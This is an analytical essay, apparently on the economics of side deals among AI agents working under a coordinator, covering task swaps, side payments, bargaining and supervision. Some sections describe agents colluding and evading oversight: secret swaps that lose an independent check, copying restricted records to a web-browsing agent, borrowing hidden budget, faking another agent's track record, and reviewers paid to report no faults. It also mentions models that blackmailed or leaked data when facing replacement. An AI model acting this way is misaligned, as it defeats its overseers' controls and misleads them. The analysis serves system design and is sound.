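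2. Suppose the deal raises the total by $G$ and has $k$ parties. Charge each party its own gain minus an equal share of $G$, so that $m_i = u_i(Q) - u_i(P) - G/k$. These payments add up to $G - G = 0$, and each party comes out ahead by $G/k$.

When A and B swap, A's gain is −2, B's is 6 and $G$ is 4. Under the formula, B pays 6 − 2 = 4 and A pays −2 − 2 = −4, which means A receives 4. This is the same price that Sandholm's halfway rule gave.

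A deal that lowers the agents' total can therefore never suit all its parties. The proof assumes that each agent cares only about what it holds. The total also leaves out the coordinator and anyone else a deal might harm.

Endriss and colleagues use this result to give a short proof of a theorem by Sandholm from 1998. If the agents keep making deals that suit all the parties, they will reach the best possible allocation, whatever the order of the deals. Each deal raises the total, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation, and because there are only finitely many allocations, they must eventually stop. If they stopped at one that wasn't the best, moving straight to the best one would raise the total. Some set of payments would make that move acceptable to everyone, so the agents would still have a deal to make.

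No early deal can spoil a later one, so the agents don't need a plan. If they run out of time, every deal they made was still an improvement.

The theorem depends on the payments. Without them, an agent refuses any deal that leaves it worse off, and Endriss and colleagues can guarantee only that the agents reach an allocation where no agent can gain unless another loses. The mistaken assignment of X and Y is already such an allocation, because the swap would leave A worse off by 2. Agents in current products can rarely pay each other, so this is one of the view's weakest points for now.

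### When swaps get stuck

The theorem also allows deals of any size and shape. Sandholm sorted them into types:

- **One task.** An agent passes a single task to another agent, as in the Contract Net.
- **Cluster.** An agent passes several tasks to another agent at once.
- **Swap.** Two agents exchange one task each.
- **Multiagent.** Several agents trade together, and each passes at most one task to each of the others.
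- **Combined.** Any mixture of these.

The simple types of deal can all fail where a more complicated one would work. Endriss and colleagues give an example with two resources, such as two reserved computers. The first agent has both and values the pair at 7, but would value one alone at only 2 and the other at 3. The second agent values either one at 3 and the pair at 8. If the first agent sells a single computer, it loses at least 4 in value and the second gains only 3, so they can't agree on a price. If it sells both as a cluster, it loses 7 and the second gains 8, so a price of 7.5 suits both agents.

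Swaps can get stuck as well, as they did for the three agents in a circle. Here is a similar case with larger differences in cost, again with room for one task each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The coordinator gives task 1 to agent 1, task 2 to agent 2 and task 3 to agent 3, for a total cost of 15. If any two agents swap tasks, their combined cost rises from 10 to 11, so no side payment can make the swap worthwhile for both. If agent 1 takes task 2, agent 2 takes task 3 and agent 3 takes task 1, the total falls to 3. Each agent saves 4, so this deal needs no payments, but all three agents have to negotiate it together.

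They could also get there by two swaps, if one agent accepted a temporary loss. After agents 1 and 2 swap, the total is 16. Agent 2 now has task 1, which agent 3 can do for 1, and agent 3 has task 3, which agent 2 can do for 1. If those two then swap, the total drops to 3. But until agent 3 agrees, agent 2 holds a task that costs it 10, so agent 3 can demand almost 9 for agreeing.

Dunne (2011), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, thinks it reasonable for an agent to refuse the first step of such a plan. The agent may not trust the others to offer the second deal, or may not have the computing power to see that far ahead. Similarly, few people will send \$10 to each of five strangers because a chain letter promises them more money later.

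The rotation problem disappears if each agent can take several tasks and its total cost is the sum of their separate costs. Agent 1 can then pay agent 3 to take task 1, which saves 4, and the other two tasks can move in the same way, one at a time. Endriss and colleagues prove that one-task deals are always enough to reach the lowest total cost under these conditions. If the total is higher than that, at least one task must have a cheaper agent available, and passing it to that agent is a profitable deal. A coordinator that limits agents to one task each to simplify its own calculation may thus prevent swaps from reaching the lowest total cost.

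Without such conditions, limiting agents to a few simple types of deal can keep them from reaching the best outcome. Sandholm showed that for almost any deal, however complicated, there are some costs and a starting allocation for which the agents can reach the best outcome only by making that exact deal. Endriss and colleagues corrected the theorem by excluding deals that split into two deals between different groups of agents, since each group can make its deal independently.

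Their proof uses agents that value each bundle of items at either 1 or 0. Every agent values its bundle in the best allocation at 1, and all but one also value their starting bundle at 1. With $n$ agents, the starting total is $n - 1$, the best allocation is worth $n$, and every other allocation is worth at most $n - 1$. Only a move straight to the best allocation raises the total, so the agents cannot start with a smaller deal.

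A rule that allows only swaps therefore can't guarantee the best result. But the proof uses values chosen to make one deal indispensable, and it doesn't show how often ordinary work has this structure. When tasks have little to do with each other, one-task deals may come close to the best result.

### The cost of the search

Reaching the best allocation can take a very long time because there are so many possible deals. If $n$ agents share $m$ tasks and any agent can take any number of them, there are $n^m$ allocations. Ten agents and twenty tasks have $10^{20}$, and every allocation other than the current one is a possible combined deal. The same agents have only 9 × 20 = 180 one-task deals to consider at any moment. Sandholm's theorem guarantees that the agents will finish after finitely many deals, but in a large problem that number can be too large to complete in a practical amount of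 time.

Keeping the deals small doesn't reliably solve this. Dunne reports that deciding whether a series of profitable one-item deals leads to a given better allocation is NP-hard even for two agents. When such a series exists, its length may grow exponentially with the number of items. The number of agents in each deal also matters. Dunne constructs cases in which $k$ agents can finish in a single deal what would take exponentially many deals among at most $k - 1$ agents, and what no series of profitable deals among at most $k - 2$ could achieve. In such a case with four agents, one deal among all four reaches an allocation that profitable deals between pairs never could.

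By contrast, a coordinator that knows the costs can solve the one-to-one problem quickly, including rotations. This suggests that the agents could report their costs to a program that looks for promising deals, including those with three or more parties, and proposes each one with its payments. Any party could refuse. The program would spare the agents most of the search, and the right to refuse would protect them from its errors, at least where they know their own costs. The program would still depend on honest reports, as the coordinator does.

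Side deals are much more promising if the coordinator only wants a better assignment than its own. The agents can start with swaps and one-task deals, stop when the next deal is no longer worth looking for, and keep whatever they have gained.

### How offers of payment can backfire

The proof by Endriss and colleagues assumes that agents make any deal that would benefit all of them. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study what happens when each agent can make binding promises of payment on its own. In their model, all agents know everyone's payoffs and writing a contract costs nothing, but the result can still be inefficient.

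In the main example, two players each decide whether to contribute to something that both will use. Let the players be agents E and F, and let the shared good be a set of tests for their common code. The first contribution is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth another 3 to each, while contributing costs 5. Their payoffs, with E's first, are:

| | F contributes | F doesn't |
|---|---|---|
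| E contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| E doesn't | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so neither contributes and both get 0. Side payments seem to solve this easily. If each agent promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither gains by refusing to contribute, and both can contribute and get 2.

But these promises don't last. Given F's promise, E can do better by replacing its own with an offer to pay F 1.1 for every contribution, no matter which of them makes it. The payoffs are now:

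| | F contributes | F doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| E contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| E doesn't | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

E would also have to pay for its own contribution, so it no longer wants to contribute, whatever F does. F can see this, and its best reply is to contribute alone for a payoff of 0.1. E gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. F has the same incentive.

Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a general test for two players. An outcome can last only if it gives each player at least as much as that player could get by being the only one able to make promises. Here that amount is almost exactly 3 for each player, so a lasting outcome would have to be worth about 6 in total, but the best outcome is worth 4.

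Offers can also disrupt an outcome that was efficient from the start. In another of their examples, two players have settled on the best outcome, worth 2 to each. Either could use promises to steer the other towards an outcome worth 3 to itself and nothing to the other player. Once promises are possible, the best outcome is no longer stable. This is a problem for a coordinator that allows side payments because it expects agents to keep a good assignment.

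The theorem about deals is still correct because it concerns a different situation, in which every party accepts an agreement that fixes who holds what. E and F make promises separately and then act as they like, and what one of them does affects the other. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that work on the same thing, such as a shared program. It is much weaker for A and B, whose costs depend only on their own tasks and who can make the payment conditional on the complete swap.

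Jackson and Wilkie find that side payments do lead to an efficient outcome when only one side's actions affect the other, as when a steel mill pollutes a laundry. A third player also helps, because promises to several others are harder to undo. Suppose an agent promises to pay every other agent a large sum if it breaks its word. If there is only one other agent, that agent can cancel the penalty by promising to pay the money back, but if there are two, either would have to return both payments after receiving only one. Even a bystander with no task of its own makes it possible for E and F to both contribute.

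Side payments don't guarantee a good outcome. With three or more players, every outcome that was stable without side payments can remain stable with them, including the one where nobody contributes. Jackson and Wilkie consider players that deviate one at a time, and they expect that a group of all players but one could undo the remaining player's promises.

Jackson and Wilkie suggest using contracts that rule out further contracts between the same parties, and having a third party hold a deposit. The program that runs a group of AI agents could do both fairly easily. It could accept only deals that every party has approved, ignore later promises about the same tasks, and release each payment when the work is finished. The order of offers may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie expected it to make little difference, but a later reply, *Alternate contracts for side payments*, finds that taking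 turns making offers preserves more of a certain type of efficiency than making them simultaneously.

### Bargaining at machine prices

AI agents may be able to make deals for a fraction of what it costs people. In *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents can learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, and these tasks account for most of the costs that concerned Coase. An agent can request many quotes at once and keep haggling long after a person would have given up, because continuing uses only computing power.

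Cheap agents might also help with complicated deals. Shahidi and colleagues describe a study in which online workers described in ordinary language the kinds of task they liked. A language model used these descriptions to rank a large set of tasks, and it did so more accurately than people ranked smaller sets. A program looking for three-way rotations needs this kind of information about many tasks that an agent has never done.

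Shahidi and colleagues focus on agents that shop, look for jobs or negotiate on behalf of people. Agents under one coordinator should find partners even more easily, since the coordinator already has a list of possible ones. But their tasks are often small, and a few rounds of negotiation could use as many tokens as the task itself. A thousand agents also form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so even very short messages add up if everyone approaches everyone. Shahidi and colleagues warn of this kind of congestion, and point to employers that now receive several times as many job applications as before because applying has become easier.

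Easier communication also helps the coordinator. If A can tell B in one message what its tasks require, it can tell the coordinator just as easily, and the coordinator can then correct the assignment itself. Low transaction costs favour side deals mainly where agents learn things faster than the coordinator can replan, or where they would act on information they have no reason to report.

Side deals require clear rights, which easier communication does not establish. The swap between A and B assumes that A has the right to give Y away. If the coordinator can take the task back at any moment, B gets very little for its payment of 4. Whoever runs the system has to decide what an agent may transfer and which agent is responsible if a subcontractor fails. Shahidi and colleagues raise related questions about liability and identity in open markets, where a single party could pose as many agents.

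Some transactions also take considerable effort. Checking a deal is easy if a program can test the result, as it often can with code. But if B has paid A for a research summary, B may have to read most of the sources itself to find out whether the summary is any good.

Hidden costs are another obstacle, and Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that they can prevent deals that would benefit everyone. For example, a swap might cost A 2 and save B 6, but A might claim that it costs 5 and B that it saves only 3. If neither changes its claim, they can't agree on a price, and the swap that would have saved 4 overall doesn't happen, even if messages are free.

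## The view that side deals defeat the coordinator's purpose

Endriss and colleagues proved that when a deal suits all its parties, it leaves them better off in total. The proof doesn't cover anyone outside the deal, so such a deal can still make the whole system worse off. A coordinator often has reasons for an assignment that aren't reflected in any agent's effort, and agents that trade tasks to save effort may defeat the coordinator's purpose. On this view, the agents' joint gain is the wrong measure of a side deal.

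Agents A and B could again cut their combined cost from 11 to 7 by swapping tasks, but this time the coordinator gave X to B on purpose, because A will later check X and shouldn't check its own work. The swap still saves the agents 4, but if losing the independent check costs the system 10, the net loss is 6.

The figure of 10 could arise if X contains an error one time in five, an uncaught error causes a loss of 100, and A would find 60 percent of the errors in B's work but only 10 percent of its own. The expected loss from the swap is then 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) × 100 = 10. The loss is smaller if the check was never very independent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses. If A and B were copies of one model and A found only 30 percent of B's errors, the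 loss would be 4, and the swap would break even.

In general, let $G$ be the joint gain and $H$ the harm to everyone outside the deal. The deal changes the system's total by $G - H$, but the agents agree to it whenever $G$ is above zero. Every deal with

$$0 < G < H$$

therefore suits its parties and does more harm than good. Coase's bargaining would take care of $H$ if the coordinator took part: it would pay up to 10 to keep the check, and the agents would accept anything over 4. But it can't make that offer if it doesn't know about the deal, and agents that receive money for not swapping have a reason to threaten more swaps.

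### Harms that agents don't count

Some of these harms depend on secrecy. If A and B told the coordinator about their swap, it could ask B to check X instead, and the system would get most of the 10 back.

Telling the coordinator afterwards is less useful if the work has gone to an agent without the right permissions. Suppose X requires customer records that B may read and A may not. B can copy them to a place A can reach, such as the filesystem that agents share in Anthropic's hosted system. The coordinator may have kept the records from A because A browses the web, where a page can contain instructions that trick an agent into sending data to an outsider. B has no web access, but the deal gives A both web access and the records. If this creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak that would do 20,000 in harm, the expected harm is 20, five times the joint gain.

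Pooling budgets can concentrate risk in a similar way. Suppose ten agents have 6 units each, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of going wrong and wasting whatever it holds. If they all lend their budgets to the most productive agent, the expected waste is still 6 units, but the chance of losing all 60 rises from one in ten billion to one in ten. A coordinator that needs at least some results would rather keep the budgets separate.

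A cap on each worker's budget also serves as a checkpoint. In PORCHESTRA, a worker that runs out of budget has to pause while the orchestrator decides what to do. If workers could borrow budget from each other, a worker whose task had grown far beyond the plan could continue without the orchestrator finding out.

Private handovers also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. Suppose careless work on X saves an agent 3 units of effort and always fails, and the coordinator deducts 4 from whoever did it. The agent loses by being careless if the coordinator can always identify it. If the coordinator can trace only half of the failures, the expected deduction drops to 2 and the agent gains by being careless. The coordinator could hold B liable for X no matter who does the work, as a client does with a building contractor. B would then have a reason to choose its subcontractor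 carefully, but only if B has something to lose.

The last of these harms affects future assignments, because coordinators learn from past results which agents are good at what. Suppose strong agents succeed at a certain kind of task 90 percent of the time and weak ones 50 percent. A new agent, W, is equally likely to be either, so the coordinator tries it out on ten small tasks worth 1 each. W is in fact weak, but a strong agent, S, secretly does all ten in return for a later favour, and nine succeed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that W is strong are now

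$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.5^9 \times 0.5} \approx 40 \text{ to } 1,$$

a probability of about 98 percent. If W had done the work itself and succeeded five times, the probability would be below 1 percent.

The next task is worth 20 and arrives when S is busy. The coordinator can give it to W, which it expects to succeed 89 percent of the time, or to another agent with a dependable record of 80 percent. It chooses W, whose true rate is 50 percent, and so loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average compared with choosing the other agent. S's help had gained the coordinator about 4 in the trial, through about four extra successes, so the coordinator is about 2 worse off overall.

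A false record may not mislead the coordinator for long. Once W works alone, two failures in its next three tasks are enough to make the coordinator switch back to the other agent. A false record is most dangerous just before a single large job, or where failures take a long time to show.

Even the original swap of X and Y, which corrected a mistake, leaves a false record if nobody reports it. The coordinator sees that B finished X in 4 units, when in fact A did the work. It may then give B the next task of that kind while A is busy, and B will take 9 units.

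### A worker and its supervisor

In the cases so far, the harm is mostly a by-product of saving effort. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives the standard example of deliberate collusion. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal (the economist's term for whoever delegates the work) sees only that the parts have arrived, so it hires a supervisor to inspect a sample and report the number of faults.

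Without side payments, this arrangement works well. The supervisor earns a fixed wage and so has no reason to lie, and the principal reduces the worker's pay for each reported fault. Suppose the deduction is 2 per fault and the sample has three faults. An honest report costs the worker 6. If the worker pays the supervisor 3 to report no faults, each gains 3. Both can gain from such a deal whenever the sample has any faults, so the supervisor always reports zero and the principal learns nothing from the report. Tirole concludes that the principal wouldn't hire a supervisor.

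Rewarding the reviewer for every fault found doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is smaller than the worker's deduction, the two still gain by hiding faults. If it is the same size, their combined pay doesn't depend on the number of faults, so they can agree in advance to share it and save the effort of careful work. A larger reward would make faults profitable for the pair. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, also consider a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. An AI reviewer that took such a deal would also save tokens and have no evidence to falsify.

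Tirole acknowledges that a completely useless supervisor is an extreme case. If the principal can observe something related to quality, such as later complaints, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that, which gives the supervisor a reason to be strict. In the version Tirole published in 1986, the supervisor sometimes finds evidence of the worker's productivity and can conceal it. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, explains that the principal can still write contracts under which the supervisor and worker have no reason to conceal anything. But the principal gets less than it would if side deals were impossible.

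Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly as evidence that such coalitions exist. Foremen there usually sided with their employees, and management found it very hard to get information from them. Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions to hold, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Organisations may also use impersonal rules because they can't trust a supervisor's judgement. A coordinator of AI agents can easily apply both methods by starting a new reviewer for each task and having an ordinary program run any test that doesn't require judgement.

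### Pay that compares agents

Agents of equal rank can collude too. Coordinators have good reason to compare agents, because comparison removes the effect of luck they share. If two agents work from the same bad documentation, both will do poorly, and a coordinator that looks at only one may blame that agent. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, studied what happens to such comparisons when the agents can make side contracts.

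*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) shows how a side payment defeats a bonus for beating a colleague. Suppose effort costs an agent 1 and raises its chance of success from 20 to 60 percent. The coordinator pays 6.25 to an agent that succeeds when the other fails. Because the agents share some luck, each has an 18 percent chance of the bonus if both work and a 10 percent chance if both slack. After the cost of effort, each expects 0.625 if both slack but only 0.125 if both work.

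Without a deal, slacking together isn't stable, because an agent whose colleague slacks can raise its chance of the bonus to 42 percent by working. But the agents can agree that the winner will hand the whole bonus to the loser. Neither then gains anything by winning, so both slack. They need to see only the results, not each other's effort. To make the deal unattractive, the coordinator would have to double the bonus to 12.5, which costs more than dropping the comparison and paying each agent 2.5 for every success.

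Holmström and Milgrom allow the comparison to have any strength. In the model, which Itoh also uses, each agent's result $x$ is its effort plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The errors have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the agents' luck is unrelated and 1 if it is identical. The coordinator sees the results but not the effort, and pays agent A

$$w_A = z + v\,x_A + u\,x_B,$$

with the same formula for B. Agents dislike uncertain pay, so the coordinator has to compensate each of them by $r/2$ times the variance of its pay, where $r$ measures how much the agent dislikes risk. Without side contracts, the coordinator can set the pay in two steps:

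1. Choose $v$ to get the effort it wants. An agent works until another unit of effort would cost it $v$.
2. Choose $u$ to make pay as steady as possible. A can't affect $x_B$, so $u$ doesn't change A's effort. The best choice is $u = -\rho v$, which means that A earns less when B does well.

The two agents' combined compensation for risk is then $r v^2 \sigma^2 (1 - \rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.8, the comparison reduces it by 64 percent.

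Side contracts ruin this because they let agents set their effort together. Another unit of effort by A raises A's reward by $v$ but lowers B's by $\rho v$, so their joint gain is only $(1 - \rho)v$. When the correlation $\rho$ is 0.8, that is a fifth of A's own gain, so the agents will agree to do far less.

If the coordinator expects such agreements, it has to abandon the comparison and pay the pair $v$ for every unit that either of them produces. This can work out well if the agents see each other's effort and can hold each other to their promises. They can share all the pay equally, so that each receives $v/2$ for every unit. An agent with only half the reward would normally do less, but here each has promised to work as if it received the full $v$, and the other would notice if it didn't. In effect, as the lecture notes *Moral Hazard* put it, the coordinator faces a single agent with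 a lower dislike of risk. For two identical agents, the total compensation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r v^2 \sigma^2 (1 + \rho).$$

This is lower than the cost with comparison if the correlation is below one half. Side contracts halve the cost of risk when the agents' luck is unrelated, but make it two and a half times as high at a correlation of 0.8. The threshold can differ for agents that aren't identical, but Itoh reports that it is always above zero.

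These benefits depend on the agents seeing more than the coordinator does. If the agents see only the results, side contracts let them insure each other but not agree on effort, and the coordinator could have written the same insurance into their pay. *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* (Itoh, 1990) proves that the coordinator never gains from side contracts in this case. According to *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991), the same condition applies to insurance. Mutual help among family and friends does harm if they know no more than the insurer, but does good if they can see how much care each of them takes.

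In many AI systems, agents know very little about each other's effort. Each subagent in Anthropic's research system sees only its own conversation, while the program that runs them all could record every tool call, so side contracts between subagents can do little to help the coordinator. Agents that edit the same code are better placed to notice each other's sloppy work.

Dislike of risk is an odd assumption for an AI agent. Fleckinger and colleagues reach a similar result for agents that don't mind risk but can't pay fines, which better describes an agent with no assets. Suppose, as before, that each agent succeeds 20 percent of the time without effort and 60 percent with it, but that one agent's luck is now unrelated to the other's. Paying 2.5 for each success costs the coordinator 3 on average when both agents work. If the agents see each other's effort and can make binding deals, the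 coordinator can instead pay the pair 6.25 only when both succeed, which costs 0.36 × 6.25 = 2.25 on average. Without a deal, an agent wouldn't work for half of that bonus, because effort costs it 1 and raises its expected pay by only 0.75. But its effort also raises its colleague's expected pay by 0.75, and agents bound by a deal count both amounts.

The coordinator would do better still with agents that see each other's effort, report it honestly and make no deals. Fleckinger and colleagues point out that agents that can collude on effort could also collude on these reports.

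Itoh also considers agents that can help with each other's tasks. Rewarding them by comparison gives each a reason to spoil the other's work, so a coordinator that wants them to help has to reward each for the other's success. Side contracts can then lower the coordinator's costs further if the agents are similar enough. If they differ, they will divide each task in the way that is least burdensome for the pair, which may not be the division the coordinator wanted.

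### Whether agents have goals of their own

The models of collusion assume that agents want money or dislike effort. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the same economics applies to language models when a subagent has different goals from its supervisor and knows things the supervisor doesn't. They accept that hidden information does no harm if the goals match.

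A subagent reads material its supervisor never sees, and its explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer. The supervisor could ask to see everything, but reading it all would defeat the purpose of delegating. Rauba and colleagues distinguish an agent that conceals what it is doing from one that misleads its supervisor about what kind of agent it is, to win trust it can use later. W's borrowed record could mislead its supervisor in the second way, but W might equally have wanted help with ten difficult tasks.

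The evidence for separate goals is weaker. Rauba and colleagues rely heavily on simulations in which models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, and some blackmailed people or leaked confidential information. These experiments show that a model can act against the people it works for. They provide much less evidence about a subagent that has to look up chip prices and faces neither a threat nor an obvious conflict. Rauba and colleagues also argue that, because developers train models to optimise an objective, it is natural to treat them as maximising something. But as Hadfield and Koh observed, even the makers of such an agent can't be sure what it maximises.

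A worker with its own token cap already has a reason to want a colleague's tokens, so a conflict of interest doesn't require a wish to survive. Reid and colleagues list such mixed motives among six main ways groups of agents can fail, even when one organisation configures them all. In July 2025 they thought that most of the risk to organisations came from unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, but warned that deception could matter more as models improved. Experiments are needed to find out how often current models collude.

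Hidden information can do harm even among agents with the right goals, because the coordinator may know things they don't. Rauba and colleagues concede too much when they treat it as harmless among such agents. In the checking example, the coordinator knows why X went to B, while the agents may know only their costs. Two copies of one model whose only goal was to reduce the system's total cost would see a saving of 4, swap without payment, and leave the system 6 worse off. The same agents might copy the customer records or pool their budgets with equally good intentions. A coordinator can prevent this by explaining its reasons to the agents, but an explanation wouldn't stop a supervisor and a worker who profit from a false report.

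## The view that uncertainty about ability blocks most side deals

On this view, agents will rarely manage to make side deals, because an agent considering one can't see how much effort the work would take its partner or how well the partner would do it. When A and B consider swapping tasks X and Y, each knows only its own gain or loss and has a reason to misstate it. Side deals would then do little good or harm, and whoever runs the system could leave trading unrestricted.

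### How hidden costs stop worthwhile swaps

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study a seller with one object and a buyer who may value it more. In a task swap, A is the seller, and what it sells is its agreement to take the task that costs it more. If A's extra cost is $c$ and B's saving is $v$, the swap is worthwhile whenever $v > c$. In the paper's main example, $c$ and $v$ are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each agent knows its own number but only the probability distribution of the other's.

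If both numbers were public, the agents would swap whenever $v > c$. That happens half the time, and the average gain is then 1/3, so the expected joint gain is 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite ask how close any negotiation can come to this. They allow any procedure and any number of rounds, but neither agent may expect to lose by taking part, given what it knows about itself, and no outsider may add money. They cover every procedure at once with a result called the revelation principle. However the agents haggle, a program could ask each for its true number, work out how an agent with that number would have haggled, and impose the result. If an agent gained by lying to the program, it would also have gained by haggling differently. So they need only study rules under which both agents do best by telling the truth.

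No such rule makes every worthwhile swap happen. A program that tries to do so can keep A honest by paying A $v$, the highest cost at which the swap would still have gone ahead, so that A's pay doesn't depend on A's own report. For the same reason, it charges B only $c$. A and B then each gain $v - c$, but the swap produces $v - c$ only once, so someone else has to supply another $v - c$. This subsidy averages 1/6 in this example, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other payment scheme can make every worthwhile swap happen with less.

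Without a subsidy, the best the agents can do is to swap only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. A positive difference $d = v - c$ has density $1 - d$, so the expected joint gain is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{9}{64} \approx 0.141,$$

or about 84 percent of 1/6.

A simple procedure studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this. A names the price it wants while B names the price it will pay, and they trade at the midpoint only if B's price is higher. In equilibrium, A asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and B offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$.

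Why doesn't A just ask for its cost? If A raises its asking price $a$ a little, it receives half of the increase in every deal that still goes through. It loses the deals in which B's offer was barely high enough, and each of those was worth only $a - c$ to it. At $a = c$ those deals were worth nothing, so the first small increase is free. B's offers are spread evenly up to 3/4, and A stops raising its price when

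$$a - c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{4} - a\right),$$

which gives the formula above. B shades its offer downward for the same reason. If A's cost is 0.4 and B's saving is 0.6, A asks for about 0.52, B offers about 0.48, and they lose a swap worth 0.2. If B's saving were 0.7, it would offer 0.55 and they would trade at about 0.53.

After the failed round, A would gladly accept 0.48. But a second round doesn't help on average, because agents that expect one have less reason to make a serious offer in the first. *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, a 1987 paper on rules that have to work when agents can see each other's messages, points out that agents learn from those messages.

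These numbers partly support the view. The agents miss many worthwhile swaps, seven of every sixteen, but the missed swaps are the least valuable and together account for only 16 percent of the possible gain.

### Ways around the limit

The theorem applies only if the agents doubt whether the swap is worthwhile. If they know that A's extra cost is below 3 and B's saving is above 5, they can agree on a payment of 4 without learning anything more. Even when they have doubts, a deal is not always blocked. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. If the price is set at 2 and either side may refuse, they trade exactly when both gain. The impossibility result holds again if every value in between is also possible, however unlikely.

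A fixed price is also easy to operate, because the agents have nothing to haggle over. At a price of 1/2 in the main example, they swap when $c$ is below 1/2 and $v$ is above it. This happens a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75 percent of the maximum. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is at most half of the full gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. But choosing a sensible price takes some knowledge of typical costs, so a coordinator with records of past jobs could do it more easily than two agents that have just met.

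The agents could also agree on a rule before they know their costs. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention a method by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that makes every worthwhile trade happen without outside money. In the uniform example, one rule of this type has the agents report $c$ and $v$, swap if $v > c$, and, whether or not they swap, has B pay A

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v^2 - c^2).$$

If A reports a higher cost than it has, it avoids some swaps but receives less money, and it does best by reporting its true cost. The same is true of B. Before they learn their numbers, each expects to gain 1/12, and together they get the full 1/6. But an A that already knows its cost is 1 expects to lose 1/12, and any A with a cost above about 0.59 would rather not take part.

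So a lot depends on when the agents commit. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford 1985) examines this timing and links it to Coase's argument that bargaining leads to efficient results. People can rarely make an agreement before any of them knows their own costs, but a developer can enrol its agents in a swap rule before they receive any tasks, and can build the program so that they can't leave. This is perhaps the easiest way around the theorem for agents under one operator, though it gives up the voluntary participation that protects an agent from a bad deal.

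Another way around the theorem is to replace its assumption that an extra unit of money is worth the same to an agent however much it already holds. Garratt and Pycia (2014) do this in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and find that two parties can trade efficiently if their preferences don't depend too strongly on what each privately knows. The original assumption may fail for tokens, since a worker close to its cap should value another thousand tokens more than one that has barely started.

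Having more trading partners also helps. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists papers showing that the inefficiency shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows. When there are many sellers, an agent that asks for too much loses the deal to a competitor. But the competitors have to offer roughly the same thing, and a team of five specialists may include only one that can do X.

If the coordinator paid the subsidy, it would spend 1/6 (0.167) on average to raise the agents' joint gain by 0.026. The agents would receive the money, but few coordinators would think it well spent. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker seeking profit instead earns most by allowing only trades with a gain of at least 1/2. The expected joint gain then falls to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of that. A task marketplace that maximizes its commission would therefore block more side deals than the agents' own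 caution does.

### When the agent's ability is hidden

Hidden costs make it hard to agree on a price, and hidden ability also makes it hard for the buyer to know what it is buying. Suppose B has a task worth 10 if it succeeds, and expects only 1 from doing it alone. A might take it over. If A is able, it always succeeds, but it would have to give up other work worth 6. If A is weak, it succeeds 30 percent of the time and would have to give up other work worth 1. A knows whether it is able or weak, while B considers the two equally likely.

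The deal is worthwhile whether A is able or weak. An able A produces 10 and gives up 6, which leaves 4. A weak A produces 3 on average and gives up 1, which leaves 2. Both are more than the 1 that B gets alone. If B knew A's type, it could pay an able A 6 or a weak A 1 and would keep 3 on average. Since it doesn't know, it has to make both types the same offer. In the table, A accepts any offer that lets it at least break even.

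| B's offer | Able A | Weak A | What B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 1 | refuses | accepts | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.5 |
| Flat fee of 6 | accepts | accepts | 0.5 × (10 − 6) + 0.5 × (3 − 6) = 0.5 |
| 6 on success, otherwise nothing | accepts | accepts | 0.5 × (10 − 6) + 0.5 × 0.3 × (10 − 6) = 2.6 |

A flat fee high enough to attract an able A also attracts a weak one, so B would expect to get less than it would alone. B's best flat fee is therefore 1, which attracts only a weak A. An observer who saw only flat fees would conclude that B's uncertainty about A's ability keeps the best agents out of side deals, as the view predicts.

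The fee on success avoids this problem. An able A collects 6 every time, just enough to replace its other work. A weak A collects 6 only 30 percent of the time, for an average of 1.8, which is more than the 1 it gets from its other work. Both types of A accept, B expects 2.6, and every worthwhile deal happens. B's ignorance costs it 0.4 on average, because a weak A gets 0.8 more than it needed, but this only transfers money from B to A.

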